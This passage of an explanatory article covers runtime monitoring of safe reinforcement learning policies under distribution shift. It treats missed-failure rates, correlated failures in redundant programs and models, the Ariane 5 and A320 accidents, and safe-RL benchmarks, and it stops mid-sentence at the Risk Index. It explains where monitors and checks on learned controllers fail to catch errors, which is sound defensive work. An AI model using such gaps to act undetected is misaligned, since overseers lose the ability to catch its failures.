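# Detecting confident failure under distribution shift in safe reinforcement learning

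## Runtime checks, confident errors and unfamiliar inputs

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. An agent observes its environment, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new observation. Over many episodes it learns a *policy*, a rule that maps observations to actions. The aim is a policy with the highest expected reward. Researchers have used the method for board games, driving, manufacturing and healthcare. Reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee safety. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent that has stopped exploring and takes the best action it knows may choose an unsafe one.

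*Safe reinforcement learning* is the collection of methods for limiting dangerous behaviour by a learned policy. Some methods penalise or constrain this behaviour during training. Others work after training, including the *runtime check*, which is any component that runs alongside the policy and can raise an alarm or replace an action. In conditions that its training did not contain, a policy may take a harmful action as smoothly as it would take a good one. Whether a check can catch this error depends on whether the quantity it measures changes when the policy goes wrong.

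### The safety constraint is an average

The standard formal setting for safe reinforcement learning is the *constrained Markov decision process*. Each step of an episode earns a reward and also incurs a cost, a non-negative number that records undesirable behaviour. In a simulated running task, for instance, the cost might be one unit for every step on which the robot exceeds a speed limit. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

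$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward of an episode, $J_C$ is the expected total cost, and $d$ is the limit.

A policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still far exceed that limit in some episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give an example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. If the limit $d$ is 25, a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten has a mean cost of 10. It meets the limit on average, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit. They found the same pattern in trained policies. On a simulated navigation task, constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard algorithm, averaged a cost of 19 against a limit of 25, while the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139.

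This can happen without any change in conditions. But $J_C$ is also an average over the starting states and dynamics of the training environment. In a new environment, the same policy has a new $J_C$, which training did not constrain. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the guarantees of such methods "distribution-dependent" for this reason.

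### What can change between training and use

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in training and the conditions in use. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) splits one step of interaction into five parts that might differ: the starting state, the way a state produces an observation, the hardware or software that executes the policy, the dynamics, and the reward. A coarser division into three is more useful for designing a check, because it is based on what a check could measure.

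Sometimes the observations change. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a delivery drone that has to fly at night with a vision model trained on daytime images, in which the same streets look different.

Sometimes the dynamics change. For example, the same drone's actuators may slowly wear out, so that a command no longer has the effect it had in training. Any single camera image may look ordinary, because the evidence is in the transition, meaning what happened after the command.

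The most awkward kind of shift changes which action is right but leaves the inputs looking familiar. The best-known example comes from *CoinRun*, a simple platform game in which the coin always sits at the far end of the level during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the coin was moved elsewhere, the agent ran competently to the end of the level and missed the coin. The agent had met coins, enemies and platforms thousands of times, but reaching the end no longer meant getting the coin. More varied training can fix this particular error, though someone first has to think of moving the coin. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level coped with coins anywhere.

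### Three families of check

A *fixed bound* is a limit set in advance on an action, its rate of change or a measured state. In the insulin system that Kwon and colleagues built, one such rule forces the patient to take carbohydrates and blocks all insulin when blood glucose falls below 60 mg/dL. The rule's main advantage is that it needs no model of the patient. But a fixed bound catches a policy's error only if the error pushes a measured quantity past the limit while there is still time to act. A dose can be within the permitted range and still be wrong for the patient at that moment. Because insulin acts with a delay, the glucose reading can also be normal when the mistake is made. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note that monitors that enforce operating limits may overlook failures of the learned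 component that happen inside those limits.

A *second learner* is another trained model whose output is compared with the policy's or used to judge it. It might be a second policy, a set of policies, or a learned model that forecasts where the proposed action leads. The warning signal is a difference between two actions or among several, or a forecast that falls outside a safe range. This signal appears only if the second model is right where the policy is wrong, or at least wrong in a different direction. That condition may not hold when both models learned from the same data, because both lack examples of the same situations. Their agreement in those situations may be weak evidence that the policy is right.

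Data are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when they are unlike the training data, and an *OOD detector* scores how unlike they are. It can score single inputs, transitions or whole trajectories. The score rises with a policy failure only if whatever causes the failure also makes the data unusual in the features that the detector measures. Unfamiliar data don't always cause errors, and errors also occur on familiar data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes an image classifier that was right on 93.7% of its original test images and on 80.4% of them after the researchers doubled the brightness factor. A detector that perfectly identified brightened images would reject all of them, even though the classifier was right on about four in five. It would also accept all the original images, including the 6.3% that the classifier got wrong.

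Wibowo and colleagues give an even starker case. An agent starts on the left of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. After a shift, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The image "left" appears 70% of the time in both situations, so a detector that compares the frequencies of observations cannot detect the shift, even though "left" now means the opposite. The first evidence appears when the agent moves and the picture moves the wrong way. Delay can have a similar effect. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark of such detectors, replaces current observations with ones from up to ten steps earlier. Each old observation is normal, so a detector that measures how common individual states are has no basis for flagging it.

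A runtime check can perform well overall and still miss failures that don't affect the signal it measures. *OGAM* (2026) describes a monitor for robot policies that follow instructions given in words. It tracks whether the policy's attention (how heavily it weights different parts of the image) is on the right object. Across four policies, the monitor caught between 87% and 100% of failures and wrongly stopped 3–5% of successful runs. In most of the failures it failed to catch, the robot physically missed the object even though the policy's attention was on it, so the attention signal looked normal.

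### An alarm needs somewhere to go

Sinha and colleagues stress that a robot has to do something at every moment, including just after a monitor flags the learned component as unreliable. An alarm therefore needs to trigger a *fallback*, the action or controller that takes over. The drone's fallback might be to land, but landing on a busy road with limited sensing creates a new hazard, so the fallback needs its own safety case.

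An alarm is useful only if the robot can still take a safe action when it sounds. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) addresses this by changing what the robot does before any alarm. Its controller plans ahead with a model and adjusts normal operation slightly so that a safe recovery region stays within reach. The method explicitly does not assume a "catch-all" fallback.

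### Confident failure, and the number that measures it

A *confident failure* is a harmful or wrong action during which no confidence, agreement or limit signal in use crosses its alarm threshold. The same action may therefore no longer qualify if a better check is added. The term doesn't imply that the policy is certain in any deeper sense. A model's own confidence is one of these signals, but a weak one under shift. Sinha and colleagues note that classification networks often assign high probabilities to wrong outputs on OOD data.

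The quantity that matters is then

$$P(\text{every check stays silent} \mid \text{the policy is failing}).$$

The missed-failure probability is the fraction of failures that pass every check without raising an alarm. It covers only failures, which are rare in a decent system. It also depends on how much the checks' misses overlap. Two checks that each miss 10% of failures jointly miss 1% if their misses are independent, and 10% if both miss the same failures.

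Other, more flattering numbers are easier to collect. Here are invented counts for two checks, each running beside the same policy for 1,000 episodes.

| | Check A | Check B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Successful episodes without an alarm | 970 | 970 |
| Successful episodes with an alarm | 10 | 10 |
| Failed episodes with an alarm | 18 | 2 |
| Failed episodes without an alarm | 2 | 18 |
| Policy's success rate | 98% | 98% |
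| False-alarm rate (10 of 980) | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Share of episodes the check classifies correctly | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| **Missed-failure rate** | **10%** | **90%** |

The policy succeeds equally often in both columns. In normal running, the two checks perform identically, with the same ten false alarms. Their overall accuracies differ by only 1.6 percentage points, but Check A catches 90% of failures and Check B catches 10%. A check that never fired would have an overall accuracy of 98.0%, which is higher than Check B's.

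Months of quiet operation therefore provide almost no evidence about missed failures, because they only fill in the top two rows. Estimating the last row requires collecting enough failures. Two misses in 20 failures, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32% at the usual 95% confidence level. The failures also have to come from the right conditions, since a missed-failure rate measured on foggy camera images is no guide to the rate for worn actuators.

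### Scoring a detector on six episodes

Papers usually report results using a few standard metrics, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a detector outputs a number at every step, with higher numbers being more suspicious, and the highest number in an episode is the episode's score. The threshold is 0.5. Each failing episode goes wrong at step 40 and ends at step 100.

| Episode | Outcome | Highest score | First alarm |
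|---|---|---:|---|
| 1 | failed | 0.9 | step 45 |
| 2 | failed | 0.7 | step 60 |
| 3 | failed | 0.2 | none |
| 4 | succeeded | 0.4 | none |
| 5 | succeeded | 0.3 | none |
| 6 | succeeded | 0.1 | none |

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of successful episodes with an alarm, here 0 out of 3. The *missed-failure rate* is the share of failed episodes without an alarm, here 1 out of 3. If this detector is the only check, episode 3 is a confident failure.

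*AUROC* is the probability that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three failures and three successes make nine pairs. Episodes 1 and 2 each outscore all three successes, and episode 3 outscores only episode 6, so the failure scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.78. The calculation doesn't use a threshold, which makes AUROC convenient for comparing detectors but means it can't replace a missed-failure rate. The AUROC stays at 0.78 wherever the threshold is set, but catching episode 3 would require a threshold below 0.2, which would also set off alarms on episodes 4 and 5 and raise the false-alarm rate to two in three.

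*Detection delay* is the time between things going wrong and the alarm. It is 5 steps in episode 1 and 20 in episode 2. Episode 3 has no alarm, and researchers differ in how they score such cases. Mittag and colleagues use the last step of the episode as the alarm time, which gives a delay of 60 steps and a mean of 28.3. In *Progress Probes $P^2$*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) count from the start of the episode and, in their formal definition, average only over the failures that the monitor detects. This gives a mean detection time of 52.5 steps here. If the monitor also missed episode 2, its mean would improve to 45 even though it detected fewer failures. A detection time is therefore hard to interpret without the missed-failure rate.

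AUROC can also mislead, partly because it depends on what counts as a "bad case". In the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, a bad case is any time step after the experimenters have introduced a disturbance, whether or not the policy is failing at that step. A high score there shows that the detector responds to the disturbance, but it doesn't measure how many failures the detector would miss.

Differences in episode length can also make a failure detector look better than it is. Robot simulations commonly stop a run as soon as the task succeeds but let a failing run continue to the time limit. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports a median of 13 planning steps for successes and 28 for failures on one such benchmark, where step count alone gave an AUROC of 1.000. Any score computed over a whole episode can reflect this difference, but a monitor can't use it during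 a run because the final length isn't known yet. The paper instead compares episodes step by step, including only those still running at each step. Late in a run, the remaining successes are the unusually slow ones, so even this fairer AUROC describes a selected group.

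## Redundant programs that failed together

A second learner may share the policy's errors. Engineers studied a similar problem in hand-written software decades ago, when they measured how often separately developed programs fail together.

In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program to the same specification without talking to one another. All the programs run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority answer. With only two programs, a disagreement leaves no majority, but it can still serve as an alarm. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early uses of such pairs. In the slat and flap control of the Airbus A310, a large enough difference between the two outputs disconnected the system after a preset delay. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the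 signals red.

Advocates borrowed the argument for redundant programs from hardware. If each of two programs fails on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. Some advocates concluded that the individual programs needn't be especially good, and one suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyists. The argument holds only if the programs have no *common-mode failure*, which is the failure of two or more redundant channels from one shared cause.

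### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to write the decision program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Nine programs came from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other but let them consult any reference book. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

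All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A 28th program, already tested several million times in an earlier project, supplied the right answers. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results, and a program failed a test if any of them was wrong or if the program crashed. Even by this strict standard, six programs never failed, and the average failure rate across all 27 was about 0.07%. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million such inputs, each representing an unusual radar event, corresponded to about twenty years of use.

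To test independence, they needed to know how many coincidences chance alone would produce. Let $p_i$ be the measured failure rate of program $i$. If the programs fail independently, the chance that none of them fails on a given test is

$$P_0 = \prod_i (1-p_i),$$

the chance that exactly one fails is

$$P_1 = P_0 \sum_i \frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

and the chance that two or more fail is $1 - P_0 - P_1$. With the measured rates, this comes to about 127 tests in a million. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, where 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

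Some pairs of programs are even more striking than the total. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. Anyone using program 20 to check program 8 would have been comparing two failed runs whenever program 8 failed.

The students made similar mistakes without any contact with one another. The specification required a check on whether three points lie on a straight line. Some programs tested whether the angle at one of the points was zero but not whether it was 180 degrees, which also makes a line. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but not at the limited precision of the comparison. Roughly half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and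 Leveson didn't think the specification was the cause, since they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

Programs that share a mistake don't always fail together. The cosine mistake made two of the four programs fail on the same test only eight times, because its effect depended on the rest of each program. Unrelated mistakes could also cause failures on the same input. A runtime check depends on whether the failures coincide, so reading the code for common faults can't replace running it.

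The redundancy was still useful. Their counts imply that if you pick two of the 27 programs at random and the first one fails, the second also fails about 1.8% of the time. That is about 26 times the 0.07% expected if failures were independent, but the second program was still right in about 98% of these cases. A majority vote among three programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for a single program. If failures were independent, it would have failed on about 0.0001%. In their review of the field, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) add that these are averages, and that some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

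### The argument over the experiment

The result annoyed supporters of the method, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Nearly five years later, Knight and Leveson quoted the critics' objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

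The critics mainly complained that the experiment had not tested real N-version programming, which they described as a disciplined development process. They considered it a class assignment with a six-page specification, too little testing and no required methods. They also pointed to a later UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages. Its programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

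Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA study had counted faults but had never tested whether failures coincided. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ. Knight and Leveson's programs had also failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities damaged the critics' case most, because it also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently, and Kelly was on its team.

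The reply is convincing on the narrow question of whether independence failed. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that it failed for this one problem, and no one produced a measurement showing otherwise. The critics' broader idea, that a stricter process would reduce shared failures, may still be right, but testing it would have required applying two development processes to the same problem. Both sides also relied on students, although the reply mentions that one Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a Virginia student who had none.

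### Why separate work does not give separate failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why we should expect such coincidences even if the programmers never influence each other. Their model randomly draws a program from all those that people might write to a given specification, and an input from those that occur in use. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of possible programs that fail on input $x$, which measures how hard that input is.

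Take one fixed input $x$. Two separately drawn programs both fail on it with probability $\theta(x) \times \theta(x)$, so for that input their failures are independent. In use, though, the input varies, and the probability that both fail is the average over all inputs:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2].$$

Someone who assumes independence multiplies the two average failure rates and gets $E[\theta]^2$. By the definition of variance, the two quantities differ by exactly $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$:

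$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

A variance can't be negative, and this one is zero only if every input is equally hard. So whenever some inputs are harder than others, two programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. This is because one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes a second failure more likely.

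The effect can be very large. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.001 on 99% of inputs and 0.5 on the other 1%. One program then fails with probability

$$E[\theta] = 0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.00599,$$

and two fail together with probability

$$E[\theta^2] = 0.99 \times 0.001^2 + 0.01 \times 0.5^2 \approx 0.00250.$$

Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the second program fails when the first has failed. It is about 42%, roughly 70 times the 0.599% expected if the programs failed independently.

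A distribution shift might make the hard inputs more common. The right-hand column raises them from 1% to 20% and leaves everything else alone.

| | Original conditions | After the shift |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of hard inputs | 1% | 20% |
| One program fails | 0.599% | 10.08% |
| Both programs fail | 0.250% | 5.00% |
| Both fail, if independent | 0.0036% | 1.02% |
| **Second fails, given that the first has failed** | **42%** | **50%** |

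The last row barely changes, because the hard inputs already caused most of the failures before the shift. But joint failures become twenty times as common, because the first program now fails much more often. The excess over what independence would predict falls from a factor of 70 to about five only because single failures have become common, so the drop is not reassuring.

This is also a mild shift, since each input is as hard as before. Conditions that no programmer thought of could raise $\theta$ itself. If 90% of possible programs failed on the hard inputs in the right-hand column, the last row would rise to about 90%. Eckhardt and Lee assume a stationary stream of inputs, so their formula holds separately before and after a shift, but an engineer can't use it to predict how hard the new inputs will be.

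Adding more programs doesn't always help either. On an input where $\theta$ is 0.6, a single program is wrong 60% of the time, but a majority vote of three programs is wrong about 65% of the time. With enough programs, the majority is almost certain to be wrong on that input. Eckhardt and Lee use this to show that a voting system can be less reliable than a single program, although they consider such extreme cases unlikely.

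### When two wrong answers match

When both programs fail, comparing their outputs misses the failure only if the wrong outputs match. The 42% in the example is therefore an upper limit on the share of the first program's failures that a comparison would miss. If half of the joint failures produced the same wrong answer, the comparison would miss 21%.

How often wrong answers match depends on the kind of output. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, while two wrong steering angles are rarely identical. But the outputs of correct programs also differ slightly because of rounding, so the comparison has to allow some tolerance. In an earlier experiment on the launch problem, such small numerical differences made correct programs look faulty. With a tolerance, any two wrong answers that fall within it count as agreement.

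Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson had counted a system as failed whenever most of its programs failed, even if their errors differed. He argued that only matching errors produce a wrong result. Knight and Leveson answered that a system also fails if it produces no result when it should. They also reported that voting separately on each of the 241 results did not change their published findings.

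The appropriate definition depends on the fallback. For the Gothenburg trains, a detected joint failure turns the signals red and causes a delay. Eckhardt and Lee were considering life-critical uses such as flight control and assumed that no one could safely take over after the programs disagreed, so they counted both detected and undetected failures. For a runtime check, the missed-failure rate includes only the matching errors.

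### Different methods on purpose

If programmers find the same inputs hard, one remedy is to make them work in different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. Suppose one team must use method A and another must use method B, which might mean different programming languages, algorithms or testing rules. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the probability of a joint failure becomes

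$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, and it will be if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. In the earlier example, suppose A and B each have a hard 1% of inputs but the two sets don't overlap. Each program still fails on 0.599% of inputs, but when A fails, B now fails only about 0.18% of the time, compared with 0.599% if their failures were independent.

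In practice it is difficult to know that the hard inputs don't overlap. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, and they concede that it may be a mathematical curiosity. They still think forced diversity is worthwhile, because the covariance will probably be smaller than the corresponding variance for two programs written by the same method. The advantage can disappear if method B produces much less reliable programs than method A.

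Testing can't easily show whether failures are independent in very reliable systems. To show with 99% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, engineers need about 46,000 representative tests without a failure. For a target of one in a billion, they would need about 4.6 billion. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at such levels of reliability. Distribution shift makes testing harder still, because tests drawn from the old conditions may contain few or none of the inputs that are hard for both methods.

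Airbus used diverse software in the A320 family, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps guard against mistakes in the requirements.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference units, which measure the rocket's motion and orientation. One was active and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over. In July, the inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions reported that the two units had identical hardware and software.

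The software came from the earlier Ariane 4. One of its routines aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, which Ariane 5 didn't need. The routine calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The value had always fitted on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 followed a different early trajectory and gained horizontal velocity much faster, so the value became too large.

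The computer detected the error, but the program had no handler for it at that point in the code. The specification required a unit to report any such error and shut down its processor. The backup unit had hit the same error and shut down during the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned sharply into the airflow and broke up.

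In Eckhardt and Lee's model, two copies of one program are a single draw from the population, so if one fails on an input, the other fails on it too. Such a backup protects against a random hardware fault, which affects only one unit, but not against a design error. The board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware faults, for which switching off the faulty unit is sensible. It recommended that sensors keep sending their best available data after an error.

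A separately written backup might have kept working if, for example, its programmers had chosen a larger number format or stopped the alignment routine at lift-off. But the board also found that the units' requirements did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, so a second team working from the same requirements would have had no warning that the old range no longer applied.

### XL Airways Germany flight 888T

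In another case, the redundant parts were sensors. An Airbus A320 on lease to XL Airways Germany crashed into the sea near Perpignan on 27 November 2008, killing all seven people on board. The crew were carrying out checks before returning the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand.

The A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. The wing stalls if this angle becomes too large, so the flight computers normally limit it. According to the accident report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, workers had rinsed the aircraft a few days before the flight without protecting the sensors, and water got into two of them. The water froze during the flight, and both vanes stuck at almost the same angle, which was typical of cruise.

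The aircraft's comparison logic rejects a reading that differs from the other two. This works well if one sensor fails, or if two fail at different values. Here the two frozen sensors agreed with each other. As the aircraft slowed and its true angle rose, only the third, working vane moved, and the logic rejected its correct reading. The crew had decided to demonstrate the stall protection at low altitude, but it could not activate because the accepted readings still showed a normal cruise angle.

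A stall warning did sound, but too late to prevent the loss of control. Only the third vane can have triggered it, because the other two were stuck at their cruise angle, so the alarm evidently did not need a majority. The BEA attributed the accident to a loss of control after an improvised demonstration, during which the crew did not keep to the speeds in their test programme and did not know that the sensors were blocked. The voting logic was one contributing factor. Diverse flight software did not help, because every program received readings from the same frozen sensors.

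### Correlated errors in trained models

N-version programming was long used mostly in safety-critical systems because it was expensive. Language models have now made extra programs cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes people experimenting with many versions again. Researchers have also measured how much trained models' errors overlap.

In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) made an early, deliberately simple attempt to apply the old method to neural networks. They compared pairs of networks that read handwritten digits. The two most similar networks had error rates of 1.60% and 1.51%, and both gave the same wrong digit on 1.12% of the test images. Comparing them would have missed 70% of the first network's errors. When they paired the first network with one of a different design, the two agreed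 on a wrong digit for only 0.19% of images, or about 12% of the first network's errors. The second network in that pair was also much more accurate, so the difference in design doesn't account for the whole improvement.

*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) reports a broader set of measurements by three researchers at insurance companies, who worry about many models failing at once. They trained different kinds of model on the same data and calculated how strongly the models' errors were correlated. For models that predict house prices in California, every pairwise correlation was positive. A random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a generalized additive model had correlations with each other above 0.7, which the researchers count as strong. Two neural networks also had closely related errors.

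Correlation matters here because a comparison can only see the difference between two outputs. If both models overestimate a price by the same amount, the error cancels out. Suppose the errors of two models have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The difference between their outputs then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

The warning signal is about $1.41\sigma$ when the models' errors are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.7 it is about $0.77\sigma$, little more than half as large, although the models are just as wrong. At a correlation of 1 it is zero.

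Similar algorithms also made more correlated errors in the image tests. The errors of two convolutional networks, a design suited to images, were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of other types of model. Correlations were more widespread among large language models fine-tuned to classify financial news, which Li and colleagues attribute to the models' shared transformer architecture.

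Shared inputs had a similar effect. The researchers trained eight versions of the house-price model and withheld a different input variable from each. Their errors were moderately to strongly correlated. The correlation was strongest among the versions that had lost only a minor variable, such as the number of households, and kept the most informative ones, location and income. Withholding some inputs from a second model therefore creates little diversity if both models still rely on the same main variables.

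They also fine-tuned several pre-trained models on several tasks and found that base models with a high average error on one task tended to have a high average error on similar tasks. This suggests that a weakness in a base model can spread to many products built on it. The usefulness of a comparison check, however, depends on how often two models with the same base are wrong on the same input, which this result doesn't measure.

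Li and colleagues also kept their training sets small, did not try to make the models accurate, and tested on data much like the training data, so the correlations could be higher or lower under a distribution shift. The measurements still show what a designer can vary when choosing a second model: the algorithm, the training data, the input variables and the base model. Retraining the same network from a new random starting point, a common way to build an ensemble, varies none of these.

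## Eight safe-RL algorithms on patients they never trained on

A second policy trained with a different algorithm might catch errors that the first one makes in unfamiliar conditions. Researchers would have to test both policies in such conditions to find out, but the best-known benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning measure only how safely an agent behaves during training and how safe the trained policy is in the kind of environment it trained in.

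### What safe-RL benchmarks have tested

An early exception is *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike and colleagues, 2017), a set of small grid environments that each pose one safety problem. In its lava world, the agent has to reach a goal by crossing a bridge over a lava lake. In the test version, the bridge is one cell higher or lower. The agent receives the whole grid as input, so the change is visible, but Leike and colleagues deliberately trained it on only one layout so that the shifted bridge would be unfamiliar.

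The researchers trained two algorithms, Rainbow and A2C. Rainbow estimates the value of each action and reuses stored experience from earlier versions of its policy, while A2C learns from what its current policy does. After a million training steps, Rainbow's average return in the test world was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5, even though the researchers had discarded the worst quarter of the training runs. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

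Only running into the lava is a catastrophe, and we can't tell from an average return how often that happened. We also can't tell whether Rainbow and A2C made the same mistake on the same map, and so whether comparing their actions would have raised an alarm. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) at least separates catastrophes from other failures. It reports the share of unfamiliar test grids that an agent solves and the share in which it touches lava, and counts running out of time as an acceptable failure.

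Later, larger benchmarks had a different purpose. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) measures progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while training. Its 18 benchmark environments get a new random layout at the start of every episode, which stops an agent from memorising one route, but the training and test layouts come from the same distribution. Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends three measures: the final policy's reward, how well it satisfies the constraints, and the average cost over all of training. None of these requires testing under changed conditions, although the software lets researchers define other layout distributions.

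*Safety-Gymnasium*, a newer library of safe-RL environments that Ji, Zhang and colleagues released in 2023, appears to follow the same pattern. For example, *SafeDreamer* (2023) uses five of its tasks with identical settings in all experiments. Researchers could already change the conditions with *safe-control-gym*, which Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built for robotics. It can inject repeatable disturbances into the control inputs, the measurements and the robot's inertia.

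More recent work does test under distribution shift, mostly in small artificial worlds. Wibowo and colleagues change one part of a gridworld at a time, such as moving the agent's starting position from the bottom to the right-hand side or making stationary obstacles move one cell per step, and track the success rates of three standard algorithms. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places goals and obstacles mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edges during testing. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the 2017 gridworlds with an agent that observes only its own coordinates, so a change elsewhere on the grid leaves its input unchanged.

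The lava world itself has also been reused as a task for language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports strongly negative scores before training and steady improvement during it, with validation scores close behind. This shows that the models can learn the task, whereas Leike and colleagues asked what an agent does when the layout changes after training.

### A simulated patient and an adviser

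Kwon and colleagues' diabetes testbed uses a naturally occurring shift, the difference in how people respond to the same dose of insulin. Its simulator builds on the UVA/Padova family of models, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for simulated trials. Its differential equations describe how food moves through the gut, how insulin passes from under the skin into the blood, and how glucose moves between blood and tissue.

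The 30 virtual patients are ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. The researchers configure them for type 1 diabetes, in which the simulated body makes no insulin, and for type 2, in which it makes some but responds to it weakly. They simulate the type 2 patients both with and without an insulin pump.

Every five minutes, the policy receives 14 numbers. They include a noisy glucose reading and its trend, the insulin still active from earlier doses, the carbohydrate still in the gut, the time of day, and the time and size of the next scheduled meal. The policy then recommends a *bolus* (a single dose of insulin) and an amount of carbohydrate to eat. Patients with a pump also get a steady background supply of insulin that the policy doesn't control.

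None of the 14 numbers measures how sensitive the patient is to insulin. In an invented example, one unit lowers the training patient's glucose by 30 mg/dL and a new patient's by 60. Both have a reading of 170, and their other 13 inputs match. A policy that has learned to give two units brings the training patient down to 110, which is fine, but the new patient down to 50, which is severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood glucose). The input shows no sign of the problem until after the dose, when the new patient's glucose falls faster than the training patient's would have.

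The simulator blocks some recommendations. It rejects a bolus when the glucose reading is below 70 mg/dL, usually rejects a meal when the reading is above 200, enforces a gap between doses, and allows at most eight boluses a day. These fixed bounds apply in every experiment, including those that Kwon and colleagues describe as unshielded. But they wouldn't stop the two-unit dose in the example, because a reading of 170 is well above the 70 mg/dL minimum for a bolus.

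For each algorithm, the researchers trained nine policies, one for every combination of age group and diabetes setting. They trained each policy on a single patient, number 1 in its age group, because data from real patients are scarce. Training lasted five million five-minute steps, or nearly 48 years of simulated time, divided into one-day episodes. They then tested the policies on patients 2 to 10 without further training, assuming that these patients followed every recommendation the simulator allowed.

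### Time-in-Range and the Risk Index

The main clinical measure is *Time-in-Range*, the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. One percentage point is 14.4 minutes a day. The measure is easy to interpret, but it treats readings of 69 and 40 as equally bad.

The *Risk Index* takes the size of the deviation into account. For a glucose value $G$, the momentary risk is

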